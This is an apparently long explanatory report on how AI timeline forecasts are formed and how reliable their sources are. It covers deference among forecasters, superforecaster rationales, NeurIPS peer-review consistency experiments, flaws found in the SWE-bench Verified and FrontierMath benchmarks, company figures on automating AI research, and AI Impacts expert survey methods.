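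The two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report. Each of these four was named roughly twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Clarke also scored the answers by giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

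The remaining answers included the forecasting platform Metaculus, which did slightly better than the rest, and the surveys of machine learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. These forum users therefore relied more on a few individual forecasters than on the pooled opinion of researchers. One reader approved, saying the researchers had answered inconsistently and probably lacked practice at forecasting.

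Clarke's sample was self-selected and probably not typical even of the two forums. The survey also recorded only names, not how much respondents relied on each person or why they trusted them. The popularity of "my own view" is especially hard to interpret. People on these forums admire independent views, so respondents may claim one too readily, and nobody defined how much thinking makes a view independent. One respondent later suspected that their seemingly independent view came largely from spending time around people who repeated Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

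The results date from just before the release of ChatGPT. Since then Kokotajlo's group has published AI 2027 and its successor, so the ranking might well be different today. No later survey appears to have repeated the question. The nearest comparison comes from Epoch AI, which gave more weight than Clarke's respondents did to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, and less to Cotra.

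### How deference leads to double counting

Deferring is often sensible, because someone with an hour to spare will probably do better by adopting the forecast of a person who has spent a year on the question. Problems arise when a third person hears both forecasts and treats them as independent. Clarke's post raises the possibility that everything the community knows about timelines comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people". The number was an illustration, but if it is roughly right, people who keep hearing similar dates will become far too confident in them.

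A reader of the post described hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. Almost none of them could explain why, except that smart people they trusted believed it. The reader asked a couple of them and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI reached the threshold about a year later, so deferring to Hassabis had worked well. But anyone who treated their predictions as independent would have counted his opinion many times.

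Another reader suggested a simple rule that shows how large the error can be. A person who has no evidence of her own should multiply her odds by the odds of the person she is learning from. If she starts at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2040 and meets someone who puts the chance at 75 per cent, or 3 to 1, she should move to 3 to 1. If she meets five people who have each reached 75 per cent from separate evidence, her odds become 3⁵, or 243 to 1, a probability above 99 per cent. But if four of the five were repeating the first, her probability should be only 75 per cent.

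People can also defer without noticing. A third reader pointed out that someone who hears a technical argument for a date may think she is weighing the argument when she is really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have omitted the counterarguments or never heard them.

A formula from statistics measures how much information a group loses when its members share sources. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, averaging the forecasts divides the variance of the error by *n*. If they are correlated, averaging divides it by a smaller number:

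Effective number of independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of independent forecasters is *n* when the correlation *r* is 0, and 1 when *r* is 1, because everyone then makes the same mistake. With 91 forecasters, the number in Clarke's survey, and a correlation of 0.3, it is 91/(1 + 90 × 0.3) = 91/28, or about 3. Recruiting more people would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 3.3.

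The value 0.3 is an assumption. Measuring *r* would require comparing many forecasts with what happened, and forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't be checked yet. The result depends heavily on *r*. At a correlation of 0.1, the 91 forecasters count as about 9 independent forecasters, and at 0.01 as about 48. Clarke's ten people would correspond to a correlation of about 0.09. Even a modest overlap in sources can therefore remove most of the value of a large group.

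### The reasons experts give

Written rationales can show which evidence forecasters share. The largest collection on AI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that participants wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three rounds, with over 600,000 from experts and superforecasters and the rest from the public. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words, enough for an argument and perhaps one or two facts.

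Murphy and colleagues summarise the reasons for high and low forecasts separately for each question. The table shows some of the evidence that experts mentioned in 2025.

| Question | Reasons for a high forecast | Reasons for a low forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems | Recent jumps in the score; reasoning models are new and improving | Progress on benchmarks tends to flatten |
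| Whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics | Hassabis's statement that DeepMind was close; gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | One problem solved in 25 years; the prize rules; doubts from the president of the institute that awards it |
| General speed of AI progress | METR's time horizons; past gains from larger models | Shortages of data and energy |
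| Self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips | The growth of the operator Waymo | Earlier broken promises; the work needed in each new city |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales | High success rates in early trials | Approval often takes more than ten years |
| Private investment in AI | A rebound to about $130 billion in 2024 | Warnings from Deutsche Bank and Bain |

Most of this evidence consists of trends, company statements, benchmark scores and historical rates. Very little of it comes from machine learning papers, though METR's time horizons do. But the researchers picked these highlights to explain disagreements, so we can't tell from them how often panellists used each type of source. LEAP also gives panellists background information and past values with each question, so an expert who cites last year's investment figure may have read it in the survey.

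The highlights also show that people can use sources loosely. One expert argued that AI companionship would level off at about a quarter of American adults because that is the share who go to therapy. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the figure may have come from a survey in which about 23 per cent of adults had received counselling, medication for their mental health, or both, which is a broader group than people in therapy.

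On the Millennium Prize question, forecasters with high estimates often cited Hassabis, while those with low estimates mostly did not mention him or dismissed company claims in general. It is unclear from the rationales whether the low forecasters who did not mention him had missed his statement or thought it too weak to include.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the LEAP rationales by type of source. Murphy and colleagues have human judges and language models score the rationales for quality to award prizes, but keep the criteria secret so that panellists cannot tailor their rationales to them.

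The closest existing work is on geopolitical forecasting rather than AI. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in 55,463 rationales from the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. Several patterns concerned sources: whether the forecaster relied on an authority, used news that a simple search would find or something harder to locate, accepted a source at face value, or assessed its reliability.

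Forecasters assessed a source's reliability in fewer than 1 per cent of rationales and openly disagreed with a teammate just as rarely, so Karvetski and colleagues dropped both patterns from their analysis. But the median rationale had only 35 words, so forecasters may have judged their sources without writing it down.

These categories would not show how much peer-reviewed research forecasters use, since a journal article and an obscure news report can both count as hard to find. Karvetski and colleagues paid about $400 to score all their rationales, or 0.7 cents each. At that price, sorting several thousand LEAP rationales into new categories by source would cost tens of dollars, though someone would also have to check the results by hand.

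### One superforecaster's sources

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, gives a fuller account in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute, which runs LEAP, interviewed him about two of his forecasts.

The first question was what share of American ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Only cars at "Level 4" or above on the scale of the engineering body SAE counted. These cars can drive themselves within set conditions without a human ready to take over. Mayland first checked what counts as ride-hailing and whether SAE had changed its definitions in the past. He then checked the panel's baseline of 0.27 per cent in late 2024. It covered only Waymo, and he wondered whether competitors such as Tesla would publish equally clear figures.

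Mayland read about Waymo's history and looked at how quickly other technologies had spread. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, and he judged that self-driving cars were entering the fast part. A Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's figures suggested that the number of trips was doubling each year. He compared this with more optimistic projections and asked whether they allowed for the necessary factories, money and permits. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong and looked for the most likely cause. The forecast might be too low if Tesla could convert its existing cars, or too high if an accident led to stricter regulation.

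Mayland's median forecasts were 2.2 per cent for 2027 and 17.3 per cent for 2030. Both equal the panel's baseline of 0.27 per cent doubled once a year (0.27 × 2³ = 2.16 and 0.27 × 2⁶ = 17.28). The baseline and the annual doubling were therefore enough to produce both numbers, and everything else he read persuaded him that the trend was reasonable. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3 per cent in 2027. Mayland suspects that the experts gave too little weight to regulation and other practical obstacles.

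His second forecast was the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. He again began with the rules. LEAP required a panel of five mathematicians to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, recognises a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A solution would therefore have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by 2027. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only case so far.

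Mayland also found that the problems had been open for roughly a century on average, so he thought that "one solved in 25 years" overstated how quickly mathematicians solve them. He considered three benchmarks, FrontierMath, the Mathematical Olympiad and Humanity's Last Exam, but did not know how much he could infer from them about problems that take years of thought. He also kept in mind Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse.

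The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that DeepMind might be about a year and a half from a solution. Later press reports suggested that the problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mayland could not check the mathematics, so he had to judge whether Hassabis was likely to exaggerate. He combined this with his general expectation of very powerful AI by 2040 and settled on 2, 40 and 80 per cent. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20 per cent for 2030.

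Mayland doesn't mention a machine learning paper in either account. He relied on definitions, official rules, company figures, a bank's analysis, history, benchmarks and one executive's statement. This is one man's recollection, in an interview with an organisation he works with, so it cannot show what superforecasters do in general. But he did use expertise differently in the two cases. He departed from the experts on self-driving cars because of his own analysis, but on mathematics he deferred to an insider with an interest in the outcome, and went further than most of the panel.

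### Forecasts without visible reasons

Readers of a crowd forecast rarely get an account like Mayland's. They usually see a probability and perhaps a paragraph of general themes. When fifty superforecasters estimated how Covid-19 began, for example, the published summary listed base rates, scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies as considerations, without specifying which ones. Critics, some of them forecasters, complain that this leaves outsiders nothing to check or build on. At a minimum, they want a published forecast to list the main facts behind it and link each to a primary source. They would also like a model like Davidson's, whose numbers readers can change.

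The economist Tyler Cowen has called on people who predict that AI will destroy humanity to publish formal models, submit them for peer review, and stop relying on blog posts and long chains of verbal argument.

Some of the critics have a commercial interest, such as FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting software that displays its reasoning. Their explanation for the missing sources is still plausible. A tournament typically has thirty or more questions, because organisers need that many to tell skill from luck. Forecasters can therefore spend only a short time on each question, and they gain more from avoiding large errors across all of them than from investigating one thoroughly. Scores depend only on the probabilities forecasters give, so documenting sources does not raise them.

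Defenders of crowd forecasts argue that an average can be accurate even if nobody explains it, because people make different mistakes and many of these cancel out. Murphy and colleagues cite studies from several fields in which the combined forecast beat a large majority of the individuals, and note that a simple median does well in many settings.

Karvetski and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question, kept the ten or twenty with the highest-scoring rationales, and compared their median with the median of all thirty. The selection made little difference. The rationale scores were best at detecting bad forecasts, whose influence a median already limits. Selecting people by past accuracy, or by the quality of their rationales over a whole season, helped more.

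Human readers were not good at using rationales either, and they evidently gave too much weight to length. Other forecasters in the same tournament rated how useful each rationale was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with a measure of the rationale's length but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a second study, which used a different rating question, the correlation with accuracy was 0.19.

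These results weaken the idea that better-explained forecasts are much more accurate. They do not measure whether listing primary sources helps, and they come mostly from geopolitical questions that resolved within months. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the case for averaging assumes the individual judgements are independent and unbiased. There is particular reason to doubt this for AI timelines, because many people defer to the same few forecasters.

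Seeing forecasters' sources would help a reader judge how independent their forecasts are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on a later LEAP round, describes forecasters who agree on the direction of AI's effects but disagree deeply about the reasons. Such agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among people who have all read the same announcement. If twenty panellists raise their forecasts because of Hassabis's remark, a reader who can see their reasons will know that all twenty forecasts depend on whether he was right.

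## How reliable peer review, preprints, benchmarks and company reports are

Influential AI forecasts rely mostly on material that no conference or journal had reviewed when the forecasters used it. Conference reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, new and interesting, usually without rerunning its experiments. Acceptance at a conference is therefore only partial evidence of what forecasters want to know, which is whether the paper's numbers are right and still describe the newest systems.

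### Two committees for the same papers

The NeurIPS conference has twice tested how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly chose about 170 of the 1,678 submissions and randomly split the reviewers into two committees. Each committee reviewed the chosen papers independently, and the authors replied to both. The conference accepted any of these papers that either committee wanted.

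Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 per cent, which was close to what people had expected. Before the results were known, Lawrence had forecast 20 per cent and Cortes 25, and the median forecast on SciCast, a platform for science and technology questions, was around 30. But researchers were alarmed that each committee had rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

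*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when submissions had grown more than fivefold. This time the reviewers did not know that some papers had a second committee.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 38% | 35% |
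| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The 2021 figures include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and these are counted as agreements between the committees. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 27 per cent. But some of the disagreement was over papers that a committee had marked as borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted those cases as agreements, the disagreement rate fell from 23 to 16 per cent.

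Acceptance therefore carries some information. In 2021, when one committee accepted a paper, the other accepted it about 49 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the first had rejected it. But chance plays a large part in the decision on any single paper, and a larger part in the honours that conferences give to their best papers. The two committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention and agreed on only three, so a forecaster who trusts a result more because it was selected for a talk is relying mostly on luck.

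Few of the committees' disagreements seem to have arisen because one committee found a mistake that the other missed. The experiment's rules give a partial check on this, since a paper with one vote in favour was accepted unless someone identified a "fatal flaw". The chairs rejected four papers on that ground, and in two more cases the committees argued over whether a flaw was fatal. Nearly all the other disagreements must have been about how good or interesting the work was. Even co-authors differ on that, and they disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked the papers they had written together. A mistake that both committees overlooked would not show up in the experiment.

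Cortes and Lawrence tried to separate what reviewers share from what is personal to each of them. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Across roughly 6,000 scores, the variance was 1.28 for the judgment that a paper's reviewers shared, 0.24 for differences in reviewers' leniency, and 1.27 for opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not hold. Programme chairs can correct for leniency by comparing a reviewer's scores with those of other reviewers. After that correction, about half of the remaining variation comes from individual reviewers' opinions.

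Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the scores had predicted a paper's influence. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace to other outlets, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

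Part of that contrast is a statistical effect, because nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to see. Citations are also a doubtful measure for forecasters, since people can cite a wrong result for years. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) interprets the same data more favorably, describing the system as "noticeably better than random, but with a lot of room for improvement".

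If peer review is most reliable at rejecting weak papers, forecasters who read preprints miss much of its benefit, because they seldom see which papers were rejected. A rejected paper can stay online as a preprint, where it looks the same as an unreviewed one. In 2021, NeurIPS published the reviews of accepted papers but kept those of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to make them public.

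### The cost of waiting

Forecasters could avoid this problem by using only published, reviewed work, but they would have to wait for it. The fourth survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, the project behind the surveys by Grace and colleagues, is an extreme example of this delay. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the team collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, 21 months later. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still described the results as "coming soon".

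In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues called the 2023 survey the most recent one, although newer survey answers were already more than a year old. Those answers had moved the median date for high-level machine intelligence from 2047 to 2042, so people who quoted 2047 in the meantime were using an outdated figure.

How much the world changes during such a delay depends on the speed of the trend. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of:

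Growth = 2^(*t*/*d*)

The table applies doubling times of seven and four months, close to METR's slower and faster trends for time horizons, to some actual delays.

| Delay | Example | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2023 survey, from answers to preprint | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 4 months | NeurIPS, from submission to decision | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
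| 21 months | 2024 survey, from answers to publication | 8-fold | 38-fold |
| 24 months | 2023 survey, from answers to journal | 11-fold | 64-fold |

By this measure, the systems in use when the fourth survey came out could handle tasks 8 to 38 times as long as those handled by the systems its respondents had known.

An old measurement is still useful to a forecaster who knows its age and the trend, because she can project it forward. But the delay can hide a change in the trend. Suppose she has a 21-month-old figure and assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true one has fallen to four. She will expect 8-fold growth when there has been 38-fold growth, an error of almost fivefold, or nine months of progress at the faster rate. Delay matters less for results about method. For example, newer models did not invalidate the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that model size and data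 should grow together.

Review causes only some of these delays, since a team also needs time to clean its data and write. Preprints avoid the delay from review. The preprint by Grace and colleagues came out almost two years before the journal version and already contained the same forecasts for 2028. Readers gained little by waiting for the journal version of those forecasts, although they could not have known this in advance.

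### Faults in the benchmarks

Forecasters often use benchmark scores because they are available quickly and look objective. But according to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. Sarma and colleagues also note widespread evidence of contamination, which occurs when test problems or their solutions get into a model's training data. The model may then appear to solve a problem when it is reproducing a memorized answer.

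SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real bugs in software, had flaws despite earlier review and screening. The original SWE-bench had passed conference review, and OpenAI had paid software developers to screen the problems for this version. It contains 500 problems, each with automatic tests that decide whether a proposed fix is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that leading models' training data had included some of the benchmark's problems.

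That percentage applies only to the problems the auditors selected, but it implies at least 82 faulty problems, about one in six of the whole set. Bad tests understate a model's ability and contamination overstates it, so a forecaster can't correct an old score simply by raising or lowering it.

OpenAI had a stake in its audit of SWE-bench Verified because its own models compete on the benchmark. However, Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. OpenAI has also found errors in SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same type.

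Better peer review would probably not have prevented this. Contamination mostly happens after a benchmark is public, so the original reviewers could not have found it. The faulty tests did exist at the time, but finding them meant checking each problem to see whether a different fix could also be right, which conference reviewers do not have time to do. The auditors also had the advantage that models had become good enough for their remaining failures to look suspicious.

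In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version (described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*) of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, addressing errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. Mathematicians had checked the problems before the first release. Conference reviewers could have added little to that check, because Epoch AI keeps most of the problems secret to stop models from memorising them. This secrecy also makes it harder for readers to notice wrong answers.

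Such errors can mislead forecasters about whether progress is slowing, as well as about how capable systems are. Some experts on the LEAP panel gave low forecasts for FrontierMath because progress on benchmarks tends to flatten. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a system that solves it correctly gets no credit, so scores will level off below 100 per cent even while systems keep improving.

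Another failure at FrontierMath was that Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI's funding when it presented the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 per cent, far above earlier models, and Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its preprint. The funding became widely known in January 2025, after a LessWrong user pointed it out and reported that many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems had not been told.

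OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI kept a separate set that the company had not seen. OpenAI had also promised verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI said that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to be open. None of this shows that the score was wrong, but for several weeks readers took the benchmark to be independent of the companies whose models it tested. They would have read o3's result with more caution if they had known about OpenAI's access.

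Peer review might not have caught this either, because reviewers see a paper without its authors' names and rely on the authors to declare their funding. A reader found the problem by comparing the dated versions of the preprint that the server keeps.

### What only the companies know

AI developers know things about their systems that nobody else can measure. The most important of these for forecasting rapid progress is how much of the developers' own research AI already does. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI companies have "unmatched data" on their own workflows. Sarma and colleagues agree that the companies are best placed to track this, and think outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would do much worse.

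Some statements from AI companies are too vague to use in a forecasting model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes OpenAI's statement that "AI assistance is used in practically all parts of the company", and a similar one from Google about almost all work that involves writing code. These statements describe how widely staff use AI, but not how much time it saves them or how much of their work it does.

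In its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic rates its research work on a scale of automation from AL0 to AL5. It says that its model Claude "leads" the work at AL4, where people still supervise. By the company's count, Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. There are few sources of numbers on this subject other than the companies themselves, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes the companies' own automation figures and also draws on Anthropic's risk report and system cards.

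The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is hard to interpret without more detail. An index that counts work above a threshold can jump after a small improvement. For example, Claude might have done nearly everything on a quarter of the projects in February, with a person still making one important decision in each. If Claude could make that decision by August, the index would rise by 25 points, even though most of the labour had been automated months before. The result also depends on how Anthropic divides its research into pieces and weights them. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so part of the increase could come from newer models rating such work more generously.

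The larger difficulty is that the companies choose what to measure and when to publish. Reporting fast progress attracts investors and staff, but reporting slow progress may keep regulators away, so the direction of any bias is not obvious. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hold back measures of automation because they fear helping competitors or inviting regulation. Outsiders cannot observe how companies select the numbers they publish.

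Company evidence is still worth using, because without it forecasters would have nothing on the question that matters most for the speed of progress. A change over time within one company, measured the same way throughout, is more informative than a comparison between companies that use different definitions. Claims about a released model are more trustworthy than claims about internal work, because outsiders can test the model. An admission that embarrasses the company is also more credible than a boast. The International AI Safety Report marks company sources with an asterisk, which takes almost no effort and at least lets readers see which claims depend on them.

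Sarma and colleagues want the companies to develop standard measures of research automation that they could share if necessary. They also want independent bodies to test models' abilities using private problems that are replaced regularly. Both proposals would give forecasters figures that no single company had chosen.

### The argument over unreviewed sources

In 2023, the philosopher David Thorstad argued against relying on unreviewed work. He criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has supported much AI forecasting. He pointed out that its members publish many of their central writings as blog posts, podcasts and foundation reports.

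Thorstad's main argument is that few readers of a specialised text can tell whether it is correct, and that even those few do not want to take it on trust. Journals therefore ask experts to judge it on other readers' behalf before publication, anonymously and with the power to demand changes or reject the paper. Forum comments come from whoever chooses to write them, after people have read and shared the text. Foundations do commission reviews, but they often tell the authors who the reviewers are, and a reviewer who hopes for more paid work from the foundation has a reason to be gentle. Thorstad also knew of no case in which Open Philanthropy, where Cotra wrote her report, had dropped a publication because of bad reviews.

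He adds that unreviewed work puts off the people best able to correct it. Most academics assume that work outside the usual channels is not worth their time, so they do not read or answer it, and mistakes a specialist would see at once can go uncorrected for years.

As evidence that peer review works, Thorstad cites a survey in which 93 per cent of researchers disagreed that it is unnecessary and 89 per cent said it had improved their latest paper. This shows that researchers value review, but not that it finds errors. He also cites two studies of outcomes. Li and Agha (2015) found that grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health with better review scores led to more publications and citations, even among those that received funding. Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that papers with stronger recommendations from referees at four leading economics journals were later cited more.

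The results from NeurIPS are less encouraging, since scores did not predict citations among its accepted papers. The difference may be due to how conferences work. NeurIPS needed more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021 and decided on over 9,000 papers in four months, while a journal can choose referees for each paper and ask for several rounds of revision. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger for journals than for the conferences where most machine learning research appears, but journals also have the longest delays.

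Thorstad's critics reply that open criticism can be faster and more detailed than peer review. Their best example is the response to the AI 2027 timelines model. The first corrections came within weeks, whereas review would have taken months, and the forecast concerned events only a few years away. Few referees would attempt a critique as long as titotal's, and writing under a pseudonym gave titotal some of the protection that Thorstad wants for reviewers.

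But this kind of scrutiny depends on fame. AI 2027 attracted volunteers because so many people were talking about it, and an error in its code still went uncorrected for eight months. Less famous forecasts may get no serious readers. Fame doesn't guarantee a full check either, since nobody appears to have systematically reproduced Cotra's results. Journal editors at least make sure that someone reads every paper they send out for review.

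Peer review can be combined with other checks. Sarma and colleagues propose that institutions independent of the AI companies challenge the main assumptions of influential models, test how much the results change with the inputs, and compare predictions with what happens, as people already do for climate and economic models. This would go further than ordinary peer review, which ends at publication. One engineer in the forum debates described a more modest routine of starting with peer-reviewed papers, because they usually contain more data than blog posts, and then telephoning companies and writing to other laboratories.

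A forum post from May 2026, *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, suggests buying expert review without going through a journal, and recommends Thorstad's essay for the fuller argument. The post's author at first confused a paid review service with the academic publisher whose name appeared all over the service's website, and Google's Gemini made the same mistake when asked. The author corrected the post after a reader pointed out the error in a comment.

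## What surveys of AI researchers show

When survey teams change the wording of a question, published machine learning researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive shift by decades. These researchers know the research first-hand, including much that is never published. If that knowledge were enough to determine when advanced AI will arrive, their forecasts should stay roughly the same however the question is worded.

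### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with largely the same questions, and it defines experts by their publications. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two rounds went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. The 58 per cent of that year's respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample, so the wider invitation probably did not cause that year's change in forecast dates.

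The response rate was 17 per cent in 2022 and 15 per cent in 2023, which Grace and colleagues consider normal for a large survey of experts. They paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand, so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong views about AI's future. Most groups they checked responded at similar rates. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This low share is reassuring about bias, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not considered the question at length.

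Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a year. Half receive fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and supply the number of years. The other half receive fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supply the probabilities. The team then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs:

f(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*), for *t* > 0

Here *t* is the number of years after the survey, *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. From each curve the team gets F(*t*), the probability that the milestone has arrived by year *t*, and averages it over all *N* respondents:

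Aggregate F(*t*) = (F₁(*t*) + F₂(*t*) + … + F_N(*t*)) / *N*

The published date is the year when the respondents' average probability reaches 50 per cent. Suppose five respondents are almost certain that the wait will be 5, 10, 20, 60 and 200 years. The average of their waits is 59 years. But their average probability is 20 per cent after 5 years, 40 per cent after 10 and 60 per cent after 20, so the published answer would be 20 years. It would still be 20 years if the last respondent said 2,000 years instead of 200.

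The method limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it also adds estimates that respondents never gave. If someone gives 10, 20 and 40 per cent for 10, 20 and 50 years, the year for 50 per cent comes from the fitted curve. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report by Tom Adamczewski that revisits how to analyse the answers and includes open-source code, so anyone can try a different method on the same data.

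### The dates since 2016

The table shows when the pooled answers reach a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and of full automation of labour. It includes a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues.

| Survey taken | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2060, under another definition | – | – |
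| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 conference authors, and 524 took part. They asked about machines that could do all or almost all tasks that people can do now. AI Impacts cautions that the team reworded many questions, including this definition, which limits comparison with its own results. The team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. That group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

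The pooled HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, while the date for full automation moved later by 28 years. The apparent change in researchers' optimism over those six years therefore depends on which question is used. Since 2022, both dates have moved earlier in every round, with the biggest shift between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

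According to Portfolio, the survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses for the fourth round, all belonging to researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the team analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. Peer-reviewed publication is therefore becoming a less reliable way to find the people who build the most capable systems.

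The researchers' HLMI date has also been fairly close to AI forecasters' dates. Grace and colleagues compare their 2047 with a 2023 Metaculus median of 2039, 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2040 from Cotra. HLMI sets a higher bar than most definitions of general AI, so its date should be somewhat later even if the two groups agreed about the technology. The researchers' full-automation dates are far later than all of these.

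### Several dates from the same researchers

The 2023 survey approached human-level AI in several ways. These are the waits it produced:

| How the team obtained the wait | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents name a year for each probability | 17 |
| Respondents' estimates of past progress in their own area, projected forward | 19 |
| HLMI, both formats combined | 24 |
| HLMI, respondents name a probability for each period | 34 |
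| Full automation of labour | 93 |

For the projection, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it. If it had covered a third in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The calculation ignores acceleration, which would shorten the projected time. Sixty per cent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17 per cent said the first half.

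AI Impacts assigned the question formats at random, so the two halves of the sample should have had similar knowledge of machine learning. But one half expected HLMI in 17 years and the other in 34. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the pooled date moved between 2022 and 2023, so changing the question format had more effect than fourteen months of rapid progress in AI.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the HLMI and full-automation questions also went to different people, so the 69-year gap does not mean that individuals contradicted themselves. The gap is also partly defensible. After the questions about particular jobs, respondents named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and only then dated full automation. Thinking about that occupation may have reminded them of obstacles that others overlooked when answering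 the HLMI question, in which case 2116 is the more considered answer.

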